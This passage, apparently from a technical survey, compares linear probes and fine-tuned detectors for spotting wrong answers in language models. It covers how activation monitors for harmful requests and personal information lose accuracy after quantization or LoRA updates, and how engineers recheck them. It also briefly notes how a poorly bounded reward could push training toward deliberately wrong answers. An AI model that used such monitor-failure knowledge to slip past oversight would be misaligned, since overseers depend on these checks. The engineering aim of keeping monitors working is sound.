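More recent work suggests that the frozen features also limit what fine-tuning can learn from a small dataset. In *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, Mehri and Schütze (2026) started with relations that models have already learned, such as which continent a place is in. They replaced each answer with an arbitrary label, such as "crab" for Europe and "zebra" for Asia, and fine-tuned all of a model's weights on the new labels for some of the places. If Munich was not in the training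 data, a model trained to answer "crab" for Paris has to use the fact that the two cities are on the same continent to label Munich correctly.

Before fine-tuning, Mehri and Schütze measured how accurately a linear probe could read the original answer, such as the continent, from the model's activation at the place name. They tested eleven models of 2 to 27 billion parameters on 70 relations. Within each model, the correlation between the probe's accuracy and the fine-tuned model's accuracy on new subjects was between 0.87 and 0.92. It was still between 0.70 and 0.82 after they controlled for other explanations together: how well the model recalled the original facts, the number of possible answers, the number of training subjects, and how often the subjects appear in pretraining text.

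Every model learned its training subjects perfectly, including those from relations it then failed to generalise. The models' mistakes also tended to match the probe's. For example, if a fine-tuned model gave Munich the label for Asia, the probe was more likely than the original model to have Asia among its top answers for Munich.

It therefore makes sense to run a cross-validated probe, which takes little compute, before fine-tuning. If the probe scores barely above chance on the engineer's 2,000 training answers, fine-tuning may memorise those answers and still do badly on new ones. However, the result is a correlation, and the task used arbitrary labels for known facts, so a probe's score may be less predictive when the task is judging whether a support answer is correct. The new subjects came from the same relations as the training subjects, so the experiment tested generalisation without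 testing distribution shift.

Some fine-tuned models also make the mistakes one would expect from a readout on fixed features. *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization* analyses a readout trained to rank items from comparisons of neighbouring items, plus one comparison of items further apart that contradicts the ranking. The readout can learn this exception and still order other items correctly, but with some kinds of features it makes systematic errors. Language models fine-tuned on such comparisons generalised according to the ranking and made the kinds of errors the theory predicts. In cases like this, fine-tuning may have much the same weaknesses as a probe.

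### When the frozen features lack the needed information

Sometimes a task needs a distinction that the pretrained features don't make. Suppose the correct rule in the earlier example is y = x1 − x2, and the training data includes (1, 0) with output 1 and (0, 1) with output −1. The pretrained feature with b = (1, 1) equals 1 for both inputs, so any head gives them the same output. The best probe has v = 0 and predicts 0 for every input. Fine-tuning from v = 0.1 ends at v ≈ 0.86 and b ≈ (1.17, −1.17), which gives the correct output for every input.

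Medical imaging may offer a real case. In *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis*, Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues (2025) report that models pretrained on everyday photographs often do poorly on medical scans because scans are different, often grey, noisy, low in contrast and three-dimensional. For example, a model for outlining objects did poorly on the pancreas and spine, but versions fine-tuned on scans annotated by experts did much better on medical images. This compares fine-tuning with the unadapted model and not with a probe, so it doesn't show how much a probe alone would have helped.

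A language model could have the same problem if the support company's errors involve internal product codes that rarely appear in the model's pretraining text. The engineer can look for it by comparing a probe with a fine-tuned detector on two test sets, one similar to the training data and one from another product. If the probe does much worse on the familiar set, the frozen features probably lack information the task needs, or the probe is using the wrong layer or tokens. If the two perform similarly on the familiar set and the probe does better on the other, a likely cause is that fine-tuning distorted the features.

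### Why updating the model can break a probe

A trained probe's weights w stay fixed when a developer updates the model, but the same answer now produces a different activation. Only the part of this change that lies along w raises or lowers the probe's score.

If every raw score rises by the same amount, the AUROC stays the same but the old threshold is no longer right. Suppose the company's staff check any answer whose estimated chance of being wrong is above 10%. An answer with a raw score of −2.5 has an estimated chance of 8%, so it passes. If an update adds 1 to every score, that estimate rises to 18%, and staff have to check this answer and many similar ones.

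The AUROC falls if the direction that separates right answers from wrong ones turns away from w. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, calculates the loss for a simple case in which the two classes form equal, round clouds of activations. If the direction turns by an angle θ and nothing else changes, the separation between the classes that the probe measures is multiplied by cos θ. For a probe that starts with an AUROC of 0.90, a turn of 30° leaves 87% of the separation and an AUROC of 0.87. A turn of 60° leaves half the separation and an AUROC of 0.74, and a turn of 90° leaves no separation and an AUROC of 0.50, the same as guessing.

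*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports the most extensive test so far. It fitted linear probes to two chat models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, updated the models in up to twelve ways, and tested the original probes on the updated models. The probes were trained to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and requests that a model should refuse. Some updates quantized the model, which means storing each weight in fewer bits to make the model cheaper to run. Others trained LoRA adapters or used QLoRA, which trains an adapter on a quantized model.

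| Update | Median change in AUROC | Share of tests in which AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | Share in which it fell below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, three types | −0.002 to −0.006 | 1.9% | 0% |
| LoRA adapter | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA merged into the weights | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

It's not surprising that the probes still worked after quantization, which, unlike fine-tuning, is designed to preserve what the model computes. Running an adapter separately and merging it into the weights gave nearly identical results, so the damage from fine-tuning came from the trained change and not from how the software applied it. QLoRA's figure looks worst, but it covers only training on safety data, whereas the LoRA figures also cover training on general instructions and on removing personal information.

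How much the probes' performance fell depended heavily on what they detected. Across all updates, the AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 57% of tests for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for requests to refuse. Some of the drop for personal information probably came from adapters trained to change how the models handle such information.

The 2,520 tests combined different layers and training samples with only two models and a few trained adapters, so 43% is not a general failure rate for LoRA. The results do show that a small adapter can ruin a probe.

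In most cases, the updated activations still contained the information the probes needed. New probes fitted to them recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC in 42 tests. In a smaller check, probes applied to the model's replies lost 0.08 AUROC, compared with 0.03 for those applied to the prompts. The support company's probe is applied to replies, so it may be among those that lose more when the model is updated.

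### Updates that a probe survived

Tsatsos found much less damage after what seem to be larger updates. He fitted probes for harmful requests to four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters and applied them unchanged to two later versions of each, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 examples curated with a stronger model. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts turned by 17° to 35°. Yet the probes' AUROC changed by at most 0.03 on prompts like the probes' training prompts and by at most about 0.05 on prompts from other sources, where most changes were gains.

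On the reasoning models, the probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that newly fitted probes achieved, more than the 82% to 86% expected from the rotation alone. This may be because part of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's weights, where it can't affect the score. Larger angles were not associated with larger losses in accuracy, so measuring the angle can't replace testing the probe.

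These results conflict less with the failures above than they first appear to. Tsatsos trained on XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* used the same prompts for its refusal probe, the most stable of its four. A probe's survival on XSTest may therefore be weak evidence that a probe for personal information or wrong answers would survive.

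The AUROC also did not reflect a change in false alarms. With the default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but harmful-sounding prompts when applied to the base models, and 38% to 68% when applied to the reasoning models.

### When refitting restores only part of the loss

A probe lost accuracy as its model underwent reinforcement learning on code, and fitting a new probe recovered only about half of the loss. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, used public checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model at several stages of this training. Each prompt paired several names with tasks, added distracting words, and asked for the task that went with one of the names. They used linear probes to predict the correct task from the activation at the last token. The accuracy of the probe fitted to the base model fell from 0.864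 to 0.714 over the course of training, while that of probes fitted afresh at each checkpoint fell to 0.792.

The final gap of 0.078 shows how much the old probe had stopped matching the model. The remaining loss of 0.072 could mean that the model had lost information, or that the information was now harder to read with a linear probe. Ravulapalli and Chadha point out that their comparison can't separate these causes. In a related test on the same model, a probe's performance did not clearly decline even as the model's own answers got worse. The results come from one training run on an artificial task, so they are weak evidence about probes that detect wrong answers.

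Reinforcement learning doesn't always change activations this much. Tsatsos had to leave it out of his study because the available models trained only by reinforcement learning had almost exactly the same activations as their base models.

Training can also make information easier for a probe to read. Ravulapalli and Chadha found that a new probe's accuracy on another model rose from 0.787 to 0.953 after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which the model learns from example answers. In all eight cases Tsatsos tested, a new probe on the later model scored 0.003 to 0.052 higher than the original probe had on the base model.

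Light fine-tuning has mixed effects on how well wrong answers can be detected. In *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA and two related kinds of adapter on factual questions, using three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by a few percentage points at most. Detectors that use only the model's outputs, such as agreement among ten sampled answers or the answer's probability, often improved much more, with AUROC rising by as much as 14%. For one model on one dataset, the AUROC of the answer's probability rose from 0.70 to between 0.76 and 0.78.

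Linear probes fitted to the adapted models' activations did not improve consistently. If fine-tuning had made the models generally better at representing when they are wrong, the probes should have improved too. Hu and colleagues found that the gains in detectors that compare sampled answers coincided with less variation in answer length, so these detectors may have benefited from a more uniform style. An engineer who fine-tunes the assistant on support questions therefore can't count on getting a better probe.

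### Carrying a probe to another model

An ordinary probe trained on one model doesn't work on another model that was trained separately, even if their activations have the same width, because the numbers represent different things in each model. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) moved ordinary probes between a Llama and a Mistral model with the same width and depth, and the probes did no better than guessing.

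Their solution describes each text by its distances to a fixed set of example texts, called anchors. Each model processes the same 300 or 600 anchors. For a new text, the method joins the activations from all the model's layers into one long vector g(x) and computes its angle to the corresponding vector of each anchor:

R(x) = [angle(g(x), g(a_1)), …, angle(g(x), g(a_k))]

A linear probe then learns from these k angles. Suppose one model represents two anchors as (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a new text as (1, 1). Both angles are 45°. A second model, whose activations are rotated by 90°, represents the anchors as (0, 1) and (−1, 0) and the text as (−1, 1). All three vectors have changed, but both angles are still 45°, so a probe on the angles gives the same score. Real models differ by more than a rotation, so the method works only to the extent that the models place texts at similar distances from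 one another.

Bakker and Louizos fitted probes to some models and applied them to others, using no labels from the new model. To choose which probe to carry over, they picked the one that transferred best among the models for which they already had labels. The AUROC averages were:

| Task | Ordinary probe fitted to the same model | Anchor probe fitted to the same model | Anchor probe carried from another model |
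|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option, MMLU (school and professional subjects) | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Correct option, TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Unsafe replies, BeaverTails | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe replies, Toxic-chat | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
| Whether a mathematics solution will be correct | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

On average, the carried probes kept at least 85% of the same-model anchor probe's above-chance AUROC in each group of tasks. A probe fitted to a 1-billion-parameter Llama model also reached an AUROC of 0.948 on the 70-billion-parameter version, compared with 0.960 for a probe fitted directly to the larger model.

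Transfer failures are hard to predict without labels. On TruthfulQA, every probe transferred to Llama-3.2-3B scored near chance, although a probe fitted to that model worked well. Transferred probes that predict whether a mathematics solution is correct reached only 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, while one fitted to that model reached about 0.79. The losses from transfer were also larger when Bakker and Louizos measured the share of cases caught at a 10% false-alarm rate.

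Anchor probes also held up better than ordinary ones when Bakker and Louizos quantized two Qwen models or fine-tuned them with LoRA and QLoRA. This test used XSTest, on which ordinary probes are already fairly stable, so the advantage on other tasks is uncertain. For the support company, which has 3,000 labels of its own, a new probe is likely to be better than one carried over. The method is more useful to a company that can't label its data or share it with the people who build the probe.

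### Rechecking a probe after each update

A separately fine-tuned detector is less exposed to all of this, because it reads the assistant's text and not its activations. An update to the assistant affects it only by changing what the assistant writes. A retrained last layer that shares the assistant's earlier layers is probably about as exposed as a probe. For a probe, the engineer could use the following routine:

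1. **Save a reference set before the update.** This should include her 500 graded test answers, a separate graded set for choosing thresholds, the old model's activations for both, and the probe's AUROC and flag rate.

2. **Decide how much to check.** Quantization calls for a quick test on the reference set. Any training of the weights, including a small adapter, calls for the whole routine. If the company switches to a separately trained model, she should fit a new probe from the start.

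3. **Score the reference set with the old probe on the new model.** Both versions score the same answers, so the change in AUROC is more reliable than either AUROC alone. A fall of 0.05 or more is a sensible trigger for repair, and a smaller one may matter if staff time is tight. She should also measure the share of wrong answers caught at the usual rate of false alarms.

4. **Reset the threshold.** If the old threshold sent 15% of answers to staff and now sends 25%, she can choose a new one from the scores on the graded set that she kept for this purpose. She should do this even if the AUROC has not changed.

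5. **Fit a new probe and compare it with the old one.** This means collecting activations for the training answers again. She should choose between the two probes on validation data, since the new one may be better even when the old one still works.

6. **Grade a sample of the updated assistant's own answers.** The reference set can't reveal new kinds of error. With 300 new answers and an error rate of 10%, she would have about 30 wrong ones, enough to notice a large failure but not a small loss of accuracy.

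An operator who no longer has the training labels can try realigning the activations instead of doing step 5. The operator runs the same unlabelled texts through both versions of the model, fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, and gives the mapped activations to the old probe. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, this repaired all 111 cases that needed it. The paper counted a case as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUROC or rose above 0.70. That standard is lenient, but typical results were well above it. For personal information, the AUROC returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates.

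Operators with dozens of probes may not have time to recheck them all at once after an update. The same paper trained a predictor of which probes an update would damage, using only facts known beforehand, such as the type of update, the layer and the probe's original accuracy. When only 30% of the probes could be rechecked, following the predictor's ranking caught up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops in performance than simpler ways of choosing. On a language model not included in its training data, the predictor was barely better than a table of past averages, so it can help operators decide which probes to check first but isn't a substitute for checking them.

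If a newly fitted probe also scores well below what the old probe scored before the update, the update has probably made the information harder to read. The engineer can then try other layers or a prompted probe. If neither works, she can fine-tune a separate detector or keep the earlier version of the assistant until she has one.

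## Predicting whether an answer is correct

A fine-tuned detector usually finds wrong answers better than a probe when the new questions resemble the training questions. On unfamiliar questions, the variety of the training data seems to matter more than the choice of method. Both probes and fine-tuned detectors can keep nearly all their accuracy on a new kind of question if they were trained on varied questions, but they can do little better than guessing if they were trained on only one kind.

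### The case for fine-tuning

Kapoor and colleagues provide the clearest case for fine-tuning. They worked with six models, namely LLaMA-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Mistral-7B, and the chat version of each. The models answered questions from 16 public benchmarks covering science, common sense, reading comprehension and mathematics, which gave about 20,000 graded answers. The researchers then trained detectors to predict the grade in three ways:

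- **Probe:** a small neural network reads the last layer's activations while the model stays frozen.
- **LoRA:** the same network reads the last layer, but training also adjusts adapters in the model.
- **LoRA with a question:** training adjusts the adapters with the yes-or-no objective, so the model itself gives the verdict.

They tested the detectors on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects that was not among the 16 benchmarks. They used its original multiple-choice form and an open-ended form without the options. For comparison, they tried methods that need no training, such as asking the model for its confidence or sampling ten answers and measuring how much the answers agree.

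On multiple-choice questions, even the probe beat the untrained methods on both AUROC and calibration error. On open-ended questions, the probe did clearly worse than LoRA with a question, and good results required both the adapters and the added question. Sampling gave well-calibrated confidences that were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones. Confidences stated in words ranked answers about as well as the weaker trained methods did, but they stayed poorly calibrated even after rescaling.

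Fine-tuning did not make the detectors highly accurate, as the average AUROC of about 0.72 with a KL penalty shows.

Open-ended answers are harder to assess because the model's own probabilities are less useful. A multiple-choice answer is a single token, so its probability can serve as a confidence score. A correct free-text answer may have a low probability just because the model splits the probability among many correct phrasings. Kapoor and colleagues found that the average token probability of an open-ended answer generally didn't predict whether the answer was correct, even for the stronger models.

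### How many labels the detector needed

The fine-tuned detector needed only about 1,000 graded answers to beat the untrained methods, and it worked almost as well with that many as with 20,000. Kapoor and colleagues tested it on open-ended questions, using training sets as small as 200 answers. It performed worst with 200 and improved steadily as they added more, but the gain from each extra answer shrank further after about 5,000.

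Based on this curve, the support company's 2,000 training answers would be enough for a useful LoRA detector, though the company might need more if its errors are rarer or harder to recognise than errors on exam questions. Kapoor and colleagues also set aside 2,000 graded answers to rescale the confidences, but a few hundred would probably be enough because this step fits only one number.

### Transfer to new formats and subjects

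Kapoor and colleagues trained detectors on multiple-choice answers and tested them on open-ended ones, then did the reverse. LoRA with a question did almost as well on the new format as on the one it was trained on, although moving from multiple-choice to open-ended answers was harder. The probe failed to generalise from multiple-choice to open-ended answers. LoRA with a question, trained only on multiple-choice answers, even did better on open-ended answers than the probe trained on them.

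LoRA with a question performed about as well on social science as on other subjects, even though the training data contained almost no social science. It also gave lower confidence than the untrained model did on questions that have no answer.

Programming was a larger change from the training benchmarks, none of which involved writing code. On 62 easy programming problems, fine-tuning raised Mistral-7B's AUROC from 0.66 to 0.85 and cut its calibration error from 70% to 21%. AUROC rose by 0.23 for each of the other two models tested, but their calibration error grew by three to five percentage points. LLaMA-2-7B's AUROC is very uncertain because the model solved only two of the problems.

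### What the probe may have learned

The most informative comparison trained classifiers on general-purpose sentence embeddings instead of the model's activations. An embedding is a list of numbers that summarises a text's meaning, computed here by a separate model. These classifiers did about as well as the probe on open-ended questions, even though the embedding models had no access to the answering model's computations. The probe's score is therefore not evidence that it had found an internal sign of error. It may have learned only which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong.

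That kind of knowledge can produce a respectable AUROC. Suppose the support assistant answers 500 billing questions with 25 errors and 500 questions about a new product with 75 errors. A detector that gives every product answer a higher score than every billing answer has an AUROC of 0.64 without assessing individual answers. Within either topic its AUROC is 0.50, so it would be no better than guessing if the company later used it only on product questions.

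Kapoor and colleagues tested this possibility on the LoRA method that includes a question. They replaced every answer in the training data with an incorrect one but kept the original grades, so the detector could learn only how the grades related to the questions. This detector did about as well as the probe and significantly worse than the same method trained on the real answers. The detector trained on the real answers had therefore learned something about whether an answer fits its question, as well as which questions are hard.

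Equal scores don't prove that the probe and the embeddings use the same information. A classifier trained on both activations and embeddings would show whether the activations add predictive information beyond the text's general meaning.

The fine-tuned detectors didn't seem to depend on a model's knowledge of itself either. Mistral-7B predicted LLaMA-2-7B's errors better than LLaMA-2-7B did. This supports fine-tuning a separate open-weight model to predict errors when a company rents its assistant from a provider.

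Kapoor and colleagues' comparison probably understates how well a probe on frozen features can predict correctness. Their probe used only features from the last layer, and they did not try a prompted probe. They also tested models from 2023, and more capable models may represent more about whether an answer is correct.

### Detecting invented names and facts

Obeso and colleagues tested linear probes on newer models and much longer answers. They trained their detectors on detailed factual texts, in which Claude had marked unsupported names, dates and citations, and on short answers to trivia questions. The detectors for the two main models used about 25,000 training texts from five models. The linear probe took its input from a layer about 95% of the way through the model, and the LoRA version added adapters in the layers below.

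Both detectors score every token, and a name or date takes the highest score among its tokens. Training gradually shifted from using every token separately to using only the highest-scoring token in each marked item. This suits a phrase such as "born in 2002", where only the last digits may be wrong.

The test sets included two that the detectors had not trained on. HealthBench contains medical questions with long answers, and MATH contains mathematics problems. The untrained methods used the model's token probabilities or the agreement among ten samples, and the table gives the best of them in each case. The AUROCs were:

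| Test set | 8B model, best untrained method | 8B, linear probe | 8B, LoRA | 70B model, best untrained method | 70B, linear probe | 70B, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact (long factual texts) | 0.760 | 0.854 | 0.894 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| TriviaQA (short answers) | 0.938 | 0.918 | 0.965 | 0.842 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| HealthBench (unseen) | 0.665 | 0.856 | 0.896 | 0.647 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
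| MATH (unseen) | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

LoRA had the higher AUROC in all eight comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.05 in seven of them. But the linear probe transferred as well as LoRA did. Its AUROC was as high on HealthBench as on LongFact, and it dropped by less than 0.01 on MATH. A detector trained on frozen features can therefore work on unfamiliar questions, though one might conclude otherwise from Kapoor and colleagues' probe.

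LoRA's lead was smaller for the 70B model on all four test sets. On MATH it was only 0.01, and at a 10% false-alarm rate the linear probe caught 69% of wrong solutions while LoRA caught 65%. Two models are too few to establish a trend, but the pattern is consistent with larger models representing errors in a form that is easier to read.

Untrained methods are sometimes enough. For the 8B model, the uncertainty in the token probabilities beat the linear probe on TriviaQA, and agreement among samples narrowly beat it on MATH. Token probabilities are a useful baseline for any trained detector because they take almost no extra computation to obtain.

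MATH was a more demanding unseen test than HealthBench because it differs more from the training data. HealthBench answers are long factual texts like the training data, and the same Claude-based procedure labelled them. MATH solutions contain no names to check, and they are labelled "wrong" when the final answer is wrong. Obeso and colleagues scored each solution by its highest-scoring token. Longer solutions have more chances to contain a high score, and hard problems tend to need longer solutions, so length may have helped the detectors on MATH.

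A difference of 0.04 in AUROC can matter in practice. At a 10% false-alarm rate on LongFact with the 8B model, the linear probe caught 59% of unsupported items and LoRA caught 68%. If the support company got the same rates, LoRA would find nine more of its 100 wrong answers than the probe, and both would raise 90 false alarms. LoRA would be the better choice, since the extra computation costs only about a cent.

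The LoRA detector can also run in the same pass that the assistant uses to write the answer, but the adapters then change what the assistant writes. For the 8B model, training without a penalty on the KL divergence from the original model cut MMLU accuracy from 70.9% to 63.4%. With a strong penalty, accuracy was 71.2%, and the detector's AUROC fell only from 0.894 to 0.890.

### Choosing what to label

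Obeso and colleagues also trained linear probes on only short or only long answers. Probes trained on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of the short-answer probes when tested on short answers. Probes trained on short answers were about 0.10 behind the long-answer probes when tested on long answers, and more short examples did not close the gap. Kapoor and colleagues similarly found that training on open-ended answers transferred better to multiple choice than the reverse. Short answers are easier to grade, but the support company's staff should grade answers of the length and form that customers receive.

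Training could use fairly few long texts. Obeso and colleagues used only 2,000 for each of three other models. On LongFact, LoRA reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 0.89, and the linear probes reached 0.82 to 0.85. But each text contains many names and dates, so 2,000 texts provide far more labels than 2,000 graded support answers.

A company can use labels from a model other than its own. LoRA detectors trained on one model's texts generally came within 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC of their usual performance when they judged another model's texts. This fits Kapoor and colleagues' finding that one model can learn to predict another's errors.

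Adding a question in words did not always help. Obeso and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a given sentence contained an invented fact. This barely improved on asking the models before fine-tuning, which gave AUROCs of only 0.58 to 0.68 on long texts. Kapoor and colleagues, however, found that a similar question improved LoRA on open-ended answers. This may be because those answers were short and had one grade each, whereas a detector for long texts has to locate the error. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that other prompts or training data might have worked better.

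A more flexible probe might narrow LoRA's lead without changing the model. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* reports that a neural probe was significantly better than a linear one at detecting invented names and facts. But Kapoor and colleagues' probe was also a neural network, and LoRA still outperformed it.

### Training a model to state its confidence

A model can also learn to write a confidence after each answer, which needs no separate detector. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained models this way with reinforcement learning. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The reward for each answer is

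R = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. A right answer with 80% confidence earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, and a wrong one with the same confidence earns −0.64.

The model does best by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, stating 70% earns 0.49 on average, compared with 0.45 for stating 50% and 0.40 for stating 100%. In general, if the chance is p and the model states it accurately, the average reward is

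p − [p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p²] = p − p(1 − p) = p²

This rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Without the first term, c, the model could get a perfect reward by giving an obviously wrong answer with 0% confidence.

The penalty has to be bounded for this to work. With a logarithmic penalty, the reward would be c + c ln q + (1 − c) ln(1 − q). An answer with a 30% chance of being right would earn −0.31 on average, even if the model correctly gave its confidence as 30%. A deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would earn 0, so training could favour wrong answers on hard questions.

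Damani and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B and trained one version on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, and another on 15,000 mathematics problems. For comparison, they used ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards only right answers, and trained detectors on the resulting model's answers. One detector was a linear probe on the last layer. Another was a separate copy of Qwen2.5-7B that they fine-tuned as a classifier. Each cell gives AUROC, then calibration error:

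| Source of the confidence | HotpotQA | Six other datasets | Mathematics | Five other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.72, 36% | 0.60, 42% | 0.52, 26% | 0.52, 43% |
| Linear probe | 0.55, 10% | 0.53, 38% | 0.65, 13% | 0.53, 30% |
| Fine-tuned classifier | 0.66, 7% | 0.58, 24% | 0.78, 10% | 0.55, 33% |
| Stated confidence after RLCR | 0.69, 3% | 0.68, 21% | 0.67, 10% | 0.60, 25% |

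On familiar data, the fine-tuned classifier beat the probe by 0.11 on HotpotQA and 0.13 on mathematics. On unfamiliar data, its lead shrank to 0.05 and 0.02, and both detectors performed close to chance. The probe again read only the last layer, so a probe on another layer might have done better. That limitation doesn't apply to the classifier, which also transferred poorly.

Training on HotpotQA may have taught the detectors a cue that is absent elsewhere. Damani and colleagues removed one of the two necessary paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so a classifier could predict many errors by checking whether the necessary paragraphs were present. This cue does not help with trivia questions, which came with no paragraphs. It may not have helped much even on the HotpotQA test, which appears to use questions with both paragraphs present.

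Stated confidence transferred better from HotpotQA, where its AUROC barely changed. Damani and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that the model reasons about its uncertainty before giving a number and that it uses the same features to answer and to judge its answers. The reward reduced calibration error more than the reasoning did. The RLCR model's error on HotpotQA rose from 3% to 9% when it gave its confidence without first analysing its uncertainty. Asking the ordinary model for such an analysis lowered its error only from 37% to 34%.

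After training on mathematics, however, RLCR had an AUROC well below the classifier's on familiar problems and only 0.60 on the other datasets. Its calibration error on unfamiliar data was 21% to 25%, so high that the support company would need new labels to set a threshold from costs. A version first trained on 500 written analyses gave better confidence estimates, with an AUROC of 0.66 on unfamiliar data. But only 43.8% of its answers there were correct, compared with 52.5% for the ordinary model.

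The method also needs more computation, and it needs grades for the new answers the model writes as it trains. Damani and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each question, so one pass through the HotpotQA questions produced 640,000 answers to grade. An automatic check against known answers can supply those grades, but the support company's 3,000 existing grades cannot, because they are for other answers. After training, the RLCR model wrote 249 tokens per HotpotQA question, compared with 92 for the ordinary model. Leaving out the analysis reduced the RLCR model's output to 113 tokens.

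### Using a probe on another question set

Orgad and colleagues found in 2024 that probes that predict correctness generalise only weakly from one dataset to another, which is a long-standing problem. Later probes transfer better in some cases but still lose accuracy when trained on data from a single source.

In *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models*, Luan, Li and colleagues (2026) assume that a model's knowledge of a fact is reliable if its answer is stable under small changes to the input. Their probe, a small neural network, reads activations from an early, a middle and a late layer of the frozen model. During training, they alter the words of a question or add noise to the activations, and penalise the probe if its confidence rises as the changes get larger.

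They trained the probe on TriviaQA and tested it on CoQA, which consists of conversations about a passage, and PopQA, which asks about both well-known and obscure subjects. They measured the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC. Guessing gives a score equal to the share of positive examples instead of a fixed 0.5, so the scores are comparable only within a dataset. The results, in percent, were:

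| Model | CoQA, best untrained method | CoQA, probe trained on TriviaQA | CoQA, probe trained on CoQA | PopQA, best untrained method | PopQA, probe trained on TriviaQA | PopQA, probe trained on PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 53.3 | 71.5 | 76.1 | 20.2 | 54.5 | 63.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 53.5 | 67.7 | 81.3 | 27.0 | 53.5 | 67.1 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 62.6 | 73.1 | 89.0 | 13.8 | 48.7 | 64.0 |
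| Falcon-7B | 37.1 | 47.8 | 66.0 | 16.5 | 39.7 | 61.2 |

The transferred probe beat the untrained methods by 11 to 35 points, so it had learned something that applies beyond TriviaQA. It was still 5 to 21 points behind a probe trained on the test dataset. Luan and colleagues report this gap as 5 to 16 points, but their results for Falcon-7B include gaps of 18 and 21 points.

The transfer test did not include an ordinary probe, so these results don't show whether the stability training helped the probe transfer. On familiar data, reading several layers mattered about as much as the stability penalty. Limiting the probe to one layer cut its score on TriviaQA by 2 to 6 points, and removing the penalty cut it by 3 to 5.

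A probe that predicts whether one part of a reference is correct can fail on other parts of the same reference. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) asked models to write academic references from memory and checked each author list, title, venue, year and DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication). They trained a separate linear probe on Qwen2.5-32B for each of these five fields, with no research topic appearing in both the training and test data. Each probe had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.92 on its own field, but only between 0.46 and 0.59 on the other fields, which is close to chance.

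Chen and colleagues conclude that the model represents errors in each field differently, but part of the result may have a simpler explanation. The probe for years worked best at layer 2 of 64, where an activation probably still reflects little more than the token and its immediate context. The probe could have learned that some years are wrong more often than others, which would be useless for judging an author's name.

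Their result looks very different from that of Obeso and colleagues, whose linear probe performed about equally well on people, dates, organisations and other types of item. Obeso and colleagues trained one probe on all these types together, so its direction had to work for most of them. A probe trained only on dates can rely on cues specific to dates.

### When detectors transfer and when they don't

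The detectors that transferred best were trained on varied data. Kapoor and colleagues used 16 benchmarks, and Obeso and colleagues combined long texts on many subjects with trivia. The detectors whose performance fell close to chance were trained on HotpotQA, mathematics problems or a single field of a reference. The pattern holds for both probes and fine-tuning, since Obeso and colleagues' linear probe transferred well and Damani and colleagues' fine-tuned classifier did not.

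Variety is probably not the whole explanation, because Kapoor and colleagues' probe also learned from many benchmarks and still failed to transfer from multiple-choice to open-ended answers. A detector should also transfer more easily when the new errors arise in the same way as the old ones. An invented drug dose in a medical answer resembles an invented date in a biography, because both fill a gap in the model's knowledge. An error caused by a missing paragraph has less in common with an error in algebra.

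The studies also differ in their models, layers, labels and measures, so none of these explanations is certain. Kapoor and colleagues did not compare training on all 16 benchmarks with training on one. Obeso and colleagues report that a mixture of long and short answers gave the best overall results, but long answers alone also worked well.

The support company could run the missing comparison if its graded answers cover five products. The engineer would train one detector on 400 answers about a single product and another on 100 answers about each of four products, then test both on the fifth. Both detectors would have the same number of labels, so a consistent difference would come from the variety of the data. Repeating this with both a probe and LoRA, holding out each product in turn, would also show which method transfers better on the company's own questions.

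## Judging the quality of answers

Many answers cannot be checked against an answer key. Two replies to a customer may both be correct, but one may be clearer, and a company can ask a judge model to pick the clearer one. The labels are then people's choices between pairs of answers. As with correctness, the company can try to improve on the judge's verdicts by training a probe on the judge's activations or by fine-tuning the judge.

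Probes have beaten fine-tuning in most published comparisons on judging the quality of answers, but nobody appears to have tuned the fine-tuning recipes they beat. Fine-tuning's clearest win used only 256 labels.

### When the verdict is worse than the activations

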